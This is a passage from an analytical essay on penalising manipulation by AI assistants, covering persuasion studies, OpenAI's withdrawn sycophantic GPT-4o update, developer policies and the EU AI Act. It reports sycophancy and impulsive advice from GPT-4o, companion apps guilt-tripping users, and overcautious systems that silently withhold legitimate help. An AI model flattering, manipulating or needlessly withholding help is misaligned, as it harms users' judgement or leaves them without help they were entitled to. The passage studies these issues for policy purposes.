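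The original dataset contained errors, and the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes inconsistent screening of participants and extra rows that a merging error had added to the public data. The researchers corrected their archive, *Data from* (2024), in September 2026. Their primary analyses now cover 2,044 believers, and they still report that belief fell by about 20 per cent and that the effect lasted two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

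Members of the original team have also repeated the experiment. In *Just the Facts* (2026), belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group. A single tailored message without a conversation lowered belief by about 10 points more than the control did. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two further experiments with 1,514 adults who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. The results suggest one conversation could also make people less susceptible to theories about later events.

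Political opinions have drifted back much faster. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued for set positions on 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). They contacted participants from the first experiment again after a month. Lin and colleagues tested opinions of presidential candidates in a 2025 Nature study, in which more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Trump or Kamala Harris (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

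The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the updated version of their study of debaters and canvassers. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, a follow-up they had not planned when they registered the experiments.

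| Study | Effect right after the conversation | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | 16.8 points (before the correction) | 2 months | No significant change |
| Lin and colleagues, presidential candidates | 2.3 to almost 4 points among the other candidate's voters | 1 month | About a third, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* |
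| Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, political issues | About 10 points for GPT-4o | 1 month | 36 to 42 per cent |
| Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026, policy issues | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points |
| The same study, charitable giving | 21 pence more from a £1 bonus | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect on a new donation |

The effect doesn't seem to fade at a steady rate. If only 40 per cent of it survived each month, about 0.01 per cent would remain after ten months, but the 2026 follow-up found about 14 per cent. The two political studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. Still, a small part of the change may last much longer than the rest.

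The conspiracy results may have lasted longer because the conversations dealt with specific facts, whereas people constantly hear new arguments about politicians and taxes. That doesn't mean false beliefs fade quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which language models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories.

None of these studies compared how long manipulation and legitimate change last. Such a comparison would be hard to run ethically, because researchers would have to leave people manipulated for long enough to see whether the effect wears off. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured beliefs straight after the conversation, then debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Designers therefore have to use experiments on persuasion in general to estimate how long manipulation lasts.

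If manipulation fades as political persuasion does, the argument from irreversibility becomes weaker. In the earlier example, 20 years of harm at 1 unit a year put the threshold for blocking at 4.8 per cent. Suppose instead that the harm falls to 14 per cent of its original level after the first year and stays there. The total is then

$$1 + 19 \times 0.14 = 3.66,$$

and the threshold rises to $1/(1+3.66)$, or about 21 per cent.

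But the consequences of a belief can outlast it. In the fundraising experiment, participants' extra generosity had disappeared a few months later, but Save the Children kept the money they had donated. These experiments also tested only brief encounters, while the lonely man may talk to his companion every evening. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects.

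Blocking a legitimate change also does more harm the longer that change would have lasted. If a conversation would free someone from a false theory for two months, a penalty that prevents it makes them lose two months of seeing the matter more accurately. When manipulation and legitimate change last equally long, a longer duration increases both harms in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. Persistence favours a strong penalty only if manipulation lasts longer than the help would have, or if designers can restore the help later but can't reverse the manipulation.

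### Whether people notice manipulation

The assumption that manipulation is hidden has better support. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

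An inaccurate claim can be an honest mistake, so this isn't a direct test of whether people notice manipulation. But a false statement should be easier to catch than a hidden goal, because anyone can look it up. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

A company that waits for complaints will miss a lot of manipulation. It may even receive praise, since Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential.

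### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Not all of that is manipulation, but an assistant that encourages an angry user to act on impulse comes close to bypassing the user's judgement.

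OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A safeguard can lose its effect in this way even if nobody reduces it. Suppose the existing signals score a flattering reply 3 points below an honest one, while users' ratings score it 5 points above. If the ratings have weight $w$, the flattering reply wins when

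$$5w > 3, \quad \text{or} \quad w > 0.6.$$

Raising the weight of the ratings from 0.5 to 0.7 is enough to make the system flatter people. Adding a new reward could similarly change the effect of a manipulation penalty, so developers would need to check that effect again each time they add one.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared tasks, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. No evaluation in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

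The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI noticed this failure and withdrew the model within a week, as critics of a strong penalty can point out, but the conditions made it unusually easy to detect. The change was sudden and obvious, and it affected a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. People could compare the model with the version they had used a few days before. If the flattery had increased a little each month, or if the model had flattered only susceptible users, most people would have had no such contrast to notice.

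Restoring the old model also didn't undo the consequences for anyone who had sent a furious message to a relative or resigned from a job on the new model's advice. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a follow-up of users who had acted on such advice, so the speed of the withdrawal is weak evidence of how much harm remained.

In its first account, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help with flattery people later regret, but not with influence that changes what satisfies them. In the second, OpenAI promises evaluations for sycophancy and says it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative. This should catch more manipulation before release. It could also block an update that supports distressed users well because a tester finds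 it too warm, and neither account includes a measure of that error.

### Help that nobody knows is missing

When an assistant refuses a request, the user can see the refusal, complain about it or ask someone else. But a manipulation penalty can also teach a system to leave things out. Suppose a father mentions that he won't have his daughter vaccinated because of a rumour, then asks his assistant to book her a dental appointment. The assistant books it and says nothing about the rumour, so the father doesn't know that the assistant could have shown him why the rumour was false.

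In the original invented example, the strong penalty blocked 1,960 legitimate changes in 10,000 opportunities. Suppose that the system refuses openly in one in ten of these cases, and that half of the people refused complain. The company receives 98 complaints and hears nothing about the other 1,862 cases. If it then trains the system to change the subject instead of refusing, the complaints stop, but the penalty still blocks as much legitimate change as before.

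The harm from blocking a legitimate change of mind is temporary only if someone notices the error while the person can still benefit. According to New Atlas, people who believed that 5G masts spread the coronavirus carried out scores of arson attacks in Europe and North America in 2020. If a company had relaxed its AI's penalty in 2021, the AI might have helped some believers change their minds, but too late to prevent the fires.

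None of the persuasion and debunking experiments described here measures how much legitimate change a penalty prevents by making a system hold back. Counting refusals wouldn't measure it either, since the count would miss cases where the system stayed silent and wouldn't show what a fuller answer would have achieved. The control groups are a rough substitute, because they show what happens when an AI system talks to people without challenging their beliefs.

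In *Just the Facts*, 23.1 per cent of believers who had the debunking conversation ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group. If the system had said nothing about the theories, about 22 fewer believers in every 100 would therefore have moved from belief to doubt. In the experiments that New Atlas describes, the control group talked to the AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions, so nobody in that group had any reason to complain that the chatbot had left their theory alone.

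This probably overstates the loss from an actual penalty, which might weaken a system's arguments rather than silence it. People may also get the same facts elsewhere, as parents in one of the HPV experiments did from government materials. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that whether AI persuasion leaves citizens better informed depends on what it replaces, and that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading.

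### Tests for both errors after release

Delayed follow-up is the simplest test. Researchers record what consenting users believe, want and do, then ask them again weeks or months later and compare their answers with those of people who didn't use the system. This shows which changes last, but not which are legitimate, because a good argument and a successful trick can both have lasting effects.

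Follow-up surveys also miss people. In the 2026 study, about 69 per cent of participants in the policy experiments answered the later survey. Return rates were similar after conversations with humans and with AI systems, but a company can't assume it would see the same pattern. Users who feel embarrassed about what an assistant talked them into may be the least willing to reply.

Averages can hide rare harms. If a system moved one user in 1,000 by 50 points and no one else, the average would move by 0.05 points. The margin of error on the remaining effect in the 2026 study was about 1.5 points, 30 times as large. Researchers would also have to decide when to measure people who never stop using the system, since these people have no period after exposure in which the effect could fade.

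A second test is to ask people whether they endorse a change once they know how it came about. Researchers would reveal what the system was trying to achieve, which methods it used, who stood to gain and which of its claims were false. They could ask half the participants before revealing this and half after. Suppose 80 per cent of the first group endorse the change but only 50 per cent of the second. The gap suggests that up to 30 people in 100 approved because they didn't know something that mattered to them.

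Revealing only that the persuader was a machine would achieve little. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports that, in an experiment with 955 people, the AI's debunking also worked when it was attributed to a human expert. People may be persuaded even when they know the system's aim. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and many shifted their views anyway.

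People's answers after disclosure are still imperfect evidence. If a system has changed someone's standards, he may continue to approve of it whatever he learns. Someone else may reject a well-supported belief because she resents having been a target. The disclosure is also an attempt to influence people, so someone other than the company should write it. If the researchers describe ordinary evidence as a "persuasion technique", they will make legitimate change look worse than it is.

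Researchers could adapt this test to find blocked changes. Hackenburg and colleagues coached their debaters with a tool that could show what the AI would have said in their place at any point in a past conversation. A company could show consenting users the reply that a version with a lighter penalty would have given, and ask whether they would have wanted it. The father could then see the answer to the rumour. But he couldn't tell from one reply where months of encouragement might have led, and the test would expose him to the influence that the penalty was meant to prevent.

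Researchers would learn more by randomly assigning volunteers to versions of an assistant trained with different penalty strengths. The volunteers would agree to this without knowing which version they had. Researchers would then compare what the groups learned, whether they reached their own goals, and what they regretted. Because assignment is random, a benefit that appears under the lighter penalty but not the heavier one is evidence that the heavier penalty blocked legitimate change, even if no user noticed anything missing.

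Companies already have much of what they need to run such trials. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update compared versions on measures such as ratings and usage, but it was too short or measured too little to reveal the problem. The company has since said it may add an opt-in testing phase before some releases, which would be a good time to ask for consent.

Such a trial would detect blocked change much sooner than missed manipulation. Suppose researchers compare the weak and medium penalties from the invented example at a base rate of one in a thousand, with 10,000 opportunities for influence in each group and perfect labelling. The medium penalty would block about 400 more legitimate changes, a difference too large to be chance. It would also reduce manipulation from 6 cases to 3, but that difference could easily be chance. With 100,000 opportunities in each group, the expected counts would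 be 60 and 30, and the researchers could be fairly confident that the difference was real. A company that stopped at the smaller trial might conclude that the medium penalty blocks a lot of legitimate change without reducing manipulation.

Even with consent, researchers shouldn't give volunteers a version they expect to manipulate them seriously, so the trial can compare only penalties within a range that already seems reasonably safe. It also can't measure all the effects on people outside it, such as voters who live with the result of an election. And volunteers may not be typical. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who wouldn't choose to take part in such conversations may respond differently, and a man whose companion has taught him to distrust outsiders is unlikely to sign up.

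## Who should set the penalty strength

Even if a trial measured both error rates perfectly, someone would still have to choose between the penalties it compared. The choice looks technical because an engineer can make it by typing a number into a training script. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether such choices can be purely technical.

### The value judgement in a technical setting

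Rudner (1953) points out in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

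An engineer who sets a manipulation penalty makes the same sort of decision. If they block every influence that has more than a 4.8 per cent chance of being manipulation, they are treating one missed manipulation as just as bad as 20 blocked legitimate changes, whether or not they have thought about it. Convention can hide this judgement. Rudner quotes a remark in a statistics textbook that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, such as 5 per cent. If a team copied the penalty strength from its previous model, that would be the same kind of convention.

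Value judgements also enter before anyone chooses a threshold. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas argues that scientists also take such risks when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists later re-examined the same slides of the rats' livers twice and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven of them couldn't agree on how to classify the slides and decided by majority vote.

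If a pathologist counts every doubtful slide as cancer, dioxin looks more dangerous and regulation may become needlessly strict, while counting none of them may leave the public exposed. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help, but at the higher doses the livers also showed other damage that pathologists could recognise. Someone who labels conversations for an AI company is in a similar position, because the text usually reveals whether the assistant is selling shoes or comforting a lonely man.

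These labels can change which penalty looks best, because counting borderline cases such as mild guilt trips as manipulation raises the base rate. If the base rate rose from 2 to 6 per cent and the penalties' error rates stayed the same, the strong penalty would replace the medium one as the best of the three invented penalties at a cost ratio of 20. The labellers would have changed the choice of penalty without anyone discussing the cost ratio.

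### Whether experts can leave the choice to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies to Rudner that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The same probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating a pet monkey but not a child, so a scientist who only declares the vaccine safe or unsafe will give the wrong advice to either the vet or the doctor. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone who could reasonably accept more risk.

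His advice suits a filter, because someone other than the engineers can set its threshold. It doesn't suit a penalty in training, because the model's behaviour already reflects its developers' trade-off by the time people use it.

Developers could still follow the spirit of Jeffrey's proposal by training several versions, publishing both error rates for each and letting someone else choose. This would also show how much worse it is to give everybody the same version. Suppose two groups have 10,000 opportunities for influence each, and the cost ratio is 5 for shoppers and 50 for people in a mental health crisis. If both groups must have the same penalty, the medium one is best, with a total cost of 4,280 by the invented figures. Using the weak penalty for shoppers and the strong one for people in crisis reduces the total to 3,658.

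Even then, the experts would be making value judgements. Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Jeffrey denies that scientists need to accept such hypotheses either, but he considers this one of the strongest objections to his view. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, the philosopher Katie Steele defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

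Douglas's objection is more damaging here. An outsider who chooses between published error rates can't correct for how the labellers classified borderline cases. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing the labelling rules and reporting the error rates with and without borderline cases. Jeffrey's proposal would then give technical staff less hidden power, though they would still decide which cases to collect and when the measurements were good enough to publish.

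### Five candidates for the job

Developers have the strongest practical claim to set the penalty strength. They can train a model at several strengths, check whether a new reward has weakened the penalty, and withdraw a bad release within days, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. No outside body could have acted so quickly. But a developer may earn more when its system manipulates people, and competition corrects only some of its mistakes. Customers may leave an assistant that keeps refusing them, but they won't leave over advice they didn't know they were missing, and successful manipulation may keep them from leaving at all.

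A user knows better than any company whether she wants her assistant to push her to stop smoking. Letting her set the penalty also respects her autonomy, although a system can influence her consent and she may not think about the settings. The larger problem is that her choice can affect other people. A father who tells his assistant never to question his views on vaccines is also deciding what help his daughter gets. Voters who allow an assistant to mislead them about an election affect people who have never used it.

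Regulators can protect these outsiders and apply the same rule to every company, so that a firm doesn't lose business to a more manipulative rival by behaving well. In a democracy, voters can also replace the politicians who wrote the rule. But those politicians also depend on persuading voters. If a government classed criticism of its tax plans as manipulation, it could make every assistant in the country avoid repeating that criticism.

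Regulators also couldn't sensibly prescribe a penalty strength. A total strength of two thirds has a definite meaning in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 formula, but the same number could have almost no effect in a company's training objective. A rule that applied to many companies would have to cover tactics or error rates instead.

Professional bodies for doctors and therapists would be a good source of labelling rules for health conversations, because they have long experience of applying standards on informed consent and patient exploitation to difficult cases. No comparable profession covers AI companions or video recommendations. Professional bodies also have their own interests. An association of therapists might favour a penalty so strong that chatbots couldn't compete with its members, even though many of the people who lost the chatbots' help couldn't afford a therapist.

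A citizens' panel, whose members are chosen at random, doesn't have to sell a product or win an election. It can include people who have suffered from manipulation as well as people who have benefited from an assistant's advice. This gives its decision a legitimacy that a product team's decision lacks. But its members can't usefully vote on whether a training weight should be 0.3 or 0.6, and they can't meet again every time a company updates its model.

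### Rules that developers have published

Developers currently decide most of this themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose changes and that staff from many departments approve the final text. It also accepts something close to Rudner's conclusion, calling decisions about what counts as "helpful and safe" value-laden and saying that intelligence alone can't settle ethical trade-offs.

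OpenAI's position on persuasion has changed considerably. The first version of its Model Spec, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In one of its examples, the assistant told a user who believed the Earth was flat that it wasn't there to persuade him. Such a rule blocks a lot of legitimate change, including the conversations that reduced conspiracy beliefs in later experiments. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the second version's rules that users and developers couldn't override included a narrower ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

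OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) addresses both errors. OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. It also tells the assistant not to avoid topics in ways that, if repeated at scale, could shut some viewpoints out of public life. By default, the assistant should assume that users have a weak preference for truth, kindness and personal growth. This is a guess about what people want to become, much like the meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin want designers to learn.

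OpenAI also forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models. For example, if a user who is short of money asks about a paid plan, the assistant should explain that the free one may be enough. The rule doesn't cover revenue for a business that builds its own product on OpenAI's model. In another example, OpenAI approves of a shop's AI assistant following the owner's instructions to steer customers away from competitors' products. The ban on manipulation still applies to such businesses, but ordinary commercial steering doesn't violate it.

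OpenAI checks its models against the Model Spec with a set of scenarios called Model Spec Evals and publishes how often they comply. Outsiders can't tell from a single compliance rate which kind of error a model makes. A model that fails 5 of 100 tests may have manipulated the user in all five or withheld legitimate advice in all five, and these errors require opposite changes to the penalty.

OpenAI used to track persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it monitors and when they require extra safeguards. The first version rated persuasion on four levels from low to critical. In April 2025, OpenAI removed this category and said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Using the Model Spec makes sense if the main danger is everyday behaviour rather than a sudden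 leap in capability. But OpenAI also gave up a written threshold at which greater persuasive ability would have triggered stronger safeguards.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Businesses that use Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against the users' own interests. Anthropic also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, because withholding help can do harm.

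Anthropic's constitution comes closest to stating a numerical tolerance in its advice on dangerous requests. It suggests imagining everyone who might send a given message, and says that some tasks are so risky that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in 1,000 could use its help to harm others. Under the threshold rule, refusing at a probability of 0.1 per cent implies a cost ratio of 999. Other tasks are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because little harm can result. The 1-in-1,000 example shows that a developer can state a trade-off in numbers, but Anthropic applies it to misuse by users, not to manipulation by Claude.

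*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The level is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. King distinguishes manipulation from beneficial persuasion. But a capability level describes how much damage a model could do if misused, so a model far below that level could still manipulate a few users every day.

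| Policy | Missed manipulation | Blocked legitimate change | Stated tolerance for either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Model Spec*, October 2025 | Bans targeted or large-scale manipulation | Warns against shutting out viewpoints and being paternalistic | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, since April 2025 | No longer tracks persuasion | Not covered | None |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Limits Claude to legitimate means of influence | Treats unhelpfulness as a real cost | None for manipulation; example probabilities for misuse |
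| Google DeepMind's capability level | Covers misuse that could cause severe harm | Separates out beneficial persuasion but sets no limit on blocking it | No error rate, only a level of capability |

All three companies have published enough for outsiders to argue with their principles, but outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI would accept 50 blocked conversations to prevent one manipulation, or whether Anthropic would accept more.

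### What EU law requires

The European Union has set some limits in law rather than leaving the matter to companies. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or with that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

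Both bans have applied since February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Because the ban requires significant harm, it leaves out a lot of manipulation. If an assistant tricks a million shoppers into overpaying by €5 each, no individual shopper has suffered much. The Act also covers harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that the shoppers together suffered significant harm, but that argument might fail. Consumer law may be easier to use against such a seller.

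Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* gives two reasons for using a broader test. Small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, and before release, developers can observe a model's tactics more reliably than their eventual consequences. The paper also counts process harm, which occurs even when manipulation fails to change anything. Article 5 leaves such harm to other laws.

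In its February 2025 guidelines on Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission says persuasion is lawful, rather than manipulative, when it is transparent and respects people's autonomy, for instance by giving them accurate information and letting them weigh it. To decide whether a harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

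The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up habits such as smoking. The Commission doesn't consider the chatbot likely to cause significant harm, even if quitting is uncomfortable, so Article 5 doesn't ban it. Susser and colleagues would object that the chatbot gets people to change without letting them understand why. The law would therefore allow some influence that a penalty based on autonomy should deter.

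A developer can also face a large fine under the Act for manipulation, but none under Article 5 for training an assistant to avoid legitimate arguments. A cautious company might therefore block far more than the law requires. The harm requirement and the exception for lawful persuasion weaken that incentive, but they don't require developers to measure how much help a penalty prevents.

In July 2025 the Commission published a separate code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the Act's duties for such models. The code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The main concern about manipulation is that a model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

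Companies that sign the code still choose how much manipulation risk to accept, but they must define levels of risk, put their choice in writing and justify it to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that breach their duties under the Act. The code doesn't require companies to set or justify a limit on how much legitimate change they block.

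### Asking the public a question it can answer

The best-known attempt to let the public write rules for a language model is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. About 1,000 Americans used the online platform Polis to suggest principles for an AI system and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers combined the widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it.

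About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on one test than a model trained on Anthropic's, and it performed about as well in language and mathematics. The experiment therefore showed that a company can train a usable model on principles the public helped to write.

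We learn much less from it about penalty strength. Participants could agree with a statement, disagree or pass, and most people would presumably agree both that an AI shouldn't manipulate anyone and that it should give helpful information. Their votes don't show what they would sacrifice when the two conflict. Each person also voted on only about 3 per cent of the statements, and all of them lived in one country. The researchers decided which statements to remove, how to merge similar ones and how to turn the result into training instructions, so Douglas's point applies to public votes too.

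OpenAI also presents public input, which it calls "collective alignment", as a way to keep people in control of how its models behave. Panellists in such an exercise could read examples of both errors and then say whether they would accept 392 more people missing help like that in the examples to prevent 60 more cases of manipulation like those they had read. These are the figures for moving from the weak to the medium penalty at a base rate of 2 per cent. Anyone who says yes is implying that a case of manipulation is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a person missing help, and further questions could narrow down the ratio.

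The panel's voting method can then matter as much as its members' beliefs. In a panel of 100, 35 members might favour a cost ratio of 2, 25 a ratio of 20 and 40 a ratio of 100. If each member votes for the penalty that does least harm by their own ratio, the strong penalty wins with 40 votes. But in head-to-head votes, the medium penalty beats the strong one by 60 to 40 and the weak one by 65 to 35.

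Each increase in strength blocks more legitimate change per manipulation prevented than the one before, so every panellist has one preferred strength and likes the alternatives less the further they are from it in either direction. The strength preferred by the panellist with the middle cost ratio therefore can't lose a head-to-head vote against any other. Asking each panellist for their ratio and using the median to set the penalty would give the same result without a series of votes.

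When a company updates its system, it could keep the panel's cost ratio and adjust the training weight until the measured errors reflect that ratio. Outsiders would need to review the examples shown to the panel, since people who have just read about a chatbot encouraging a suicide will probably choose a higher ratio than people who have read about an overpriced jacket.

### Sharing the decision over a companion app

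Different groups can make different parts of the decision. A legislature, ideally after hearing from a citizens' panel, could set a limit on serious manipulation for all companies. Developers would choose the training method and publish both error rates, which independent auditors would check. Users could adjust their own assistants within the legal limit. OpenAI's Model Spec already combines fixed rules with defaults that users can change, but OpenAI writes the fixed rules itself.

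The lonely man's companion is a hard test because the company's product is his attachment. Suppose the company charges $10 a month and has 100,000 users, who stay for eight months on average. If the companion makes them feel guilty about leaving and they stay for ten months instead, the company earns $2 million more. A fine deters this only if its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds $2 million. If regulators catch one such company in ten, the fine must exceed $20 million. If regular audits raise the chance to one in two, it only has to exceed $4 million.

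Article 5 might not help him. He has lost touch with his friends gradually, and it would be hard to prove that the companion caused it or that the harm was significant. The legal minimum would protect him better if it also banned specific tactics, such as a companion saying it will be hurt if the user logs off, without requiring proof of harm. European consumer law already takes this approach to some sales tactics.

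For everything else, the law could cap the share of manipulation that the penalty misses. A cap on the overall share wouldn't protect the man. Suppose a test has 900 manipulative episodes involving ordinary users and 100 involving isolated ones. If the penalty misses 5 per cent of the first group and 55 per cent of the second, it misses 100 of the 1,000 episodes and meets a cap of 10 per cent. But it still misses most of the manipulation aimed at people like him, so the cap should apply separately to isolated users.

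Capping both errors may be impossible. None of the three invented penalties, for example, could meet a limit of 10 per cent on both missed manipulation and blocked legitimate change. Regulators could instead cap only missed manipulation and require companies to publish how much legitimate change they block. The public could then see if a company had met its cap by making the companion too cold to comfort people, and competitors would have a reason to block less.

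Within these limits, the man could ask for a warmer companion, or for one that encourages him to ring his sister. He couldn't turn off the ban on making him feel guilty when he leaves. The app should ask about these settings on a separate screen that the companion can't influence. Requests for more protection should take effect immediately, while requests for less could wait a day, so that he doesn't give up a safeguard in the middle of an emotional conversation.

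Auditors would need volunteers willing to share their chats over a long period, because conversations with AI companions are intimate and the harm may take months to appear. An auditor chosen and paid by the company would risk losing the contract by reporting bad news. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and charge the industry for them.

Auditors could get some of the most useful evidence without reading anyone's chats, by inspecting the training objective to see whether the companion is rewarded for longer conversations or renewed subscriptions. OpenAI says it intends to optimise its models' responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for "non-beneficial time-on-site". With a companion app, the dispute is over which hours are beneficial. The company could say that every evening the man spends with the companion is beneficial because he chose to spend it that way.

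Auditors could test that claim by offering some volunteers a version trained without any reward for time or renewals. If the men who used it were just as comforted but saw their friends more often, the company would find it hard to argue that the extra hours had been for their benefit. The company might still lose money by switching. A legislature that wanted the change would then have to require it of every companion app, or users might move to a rival that still made them feel guilty about leaving.
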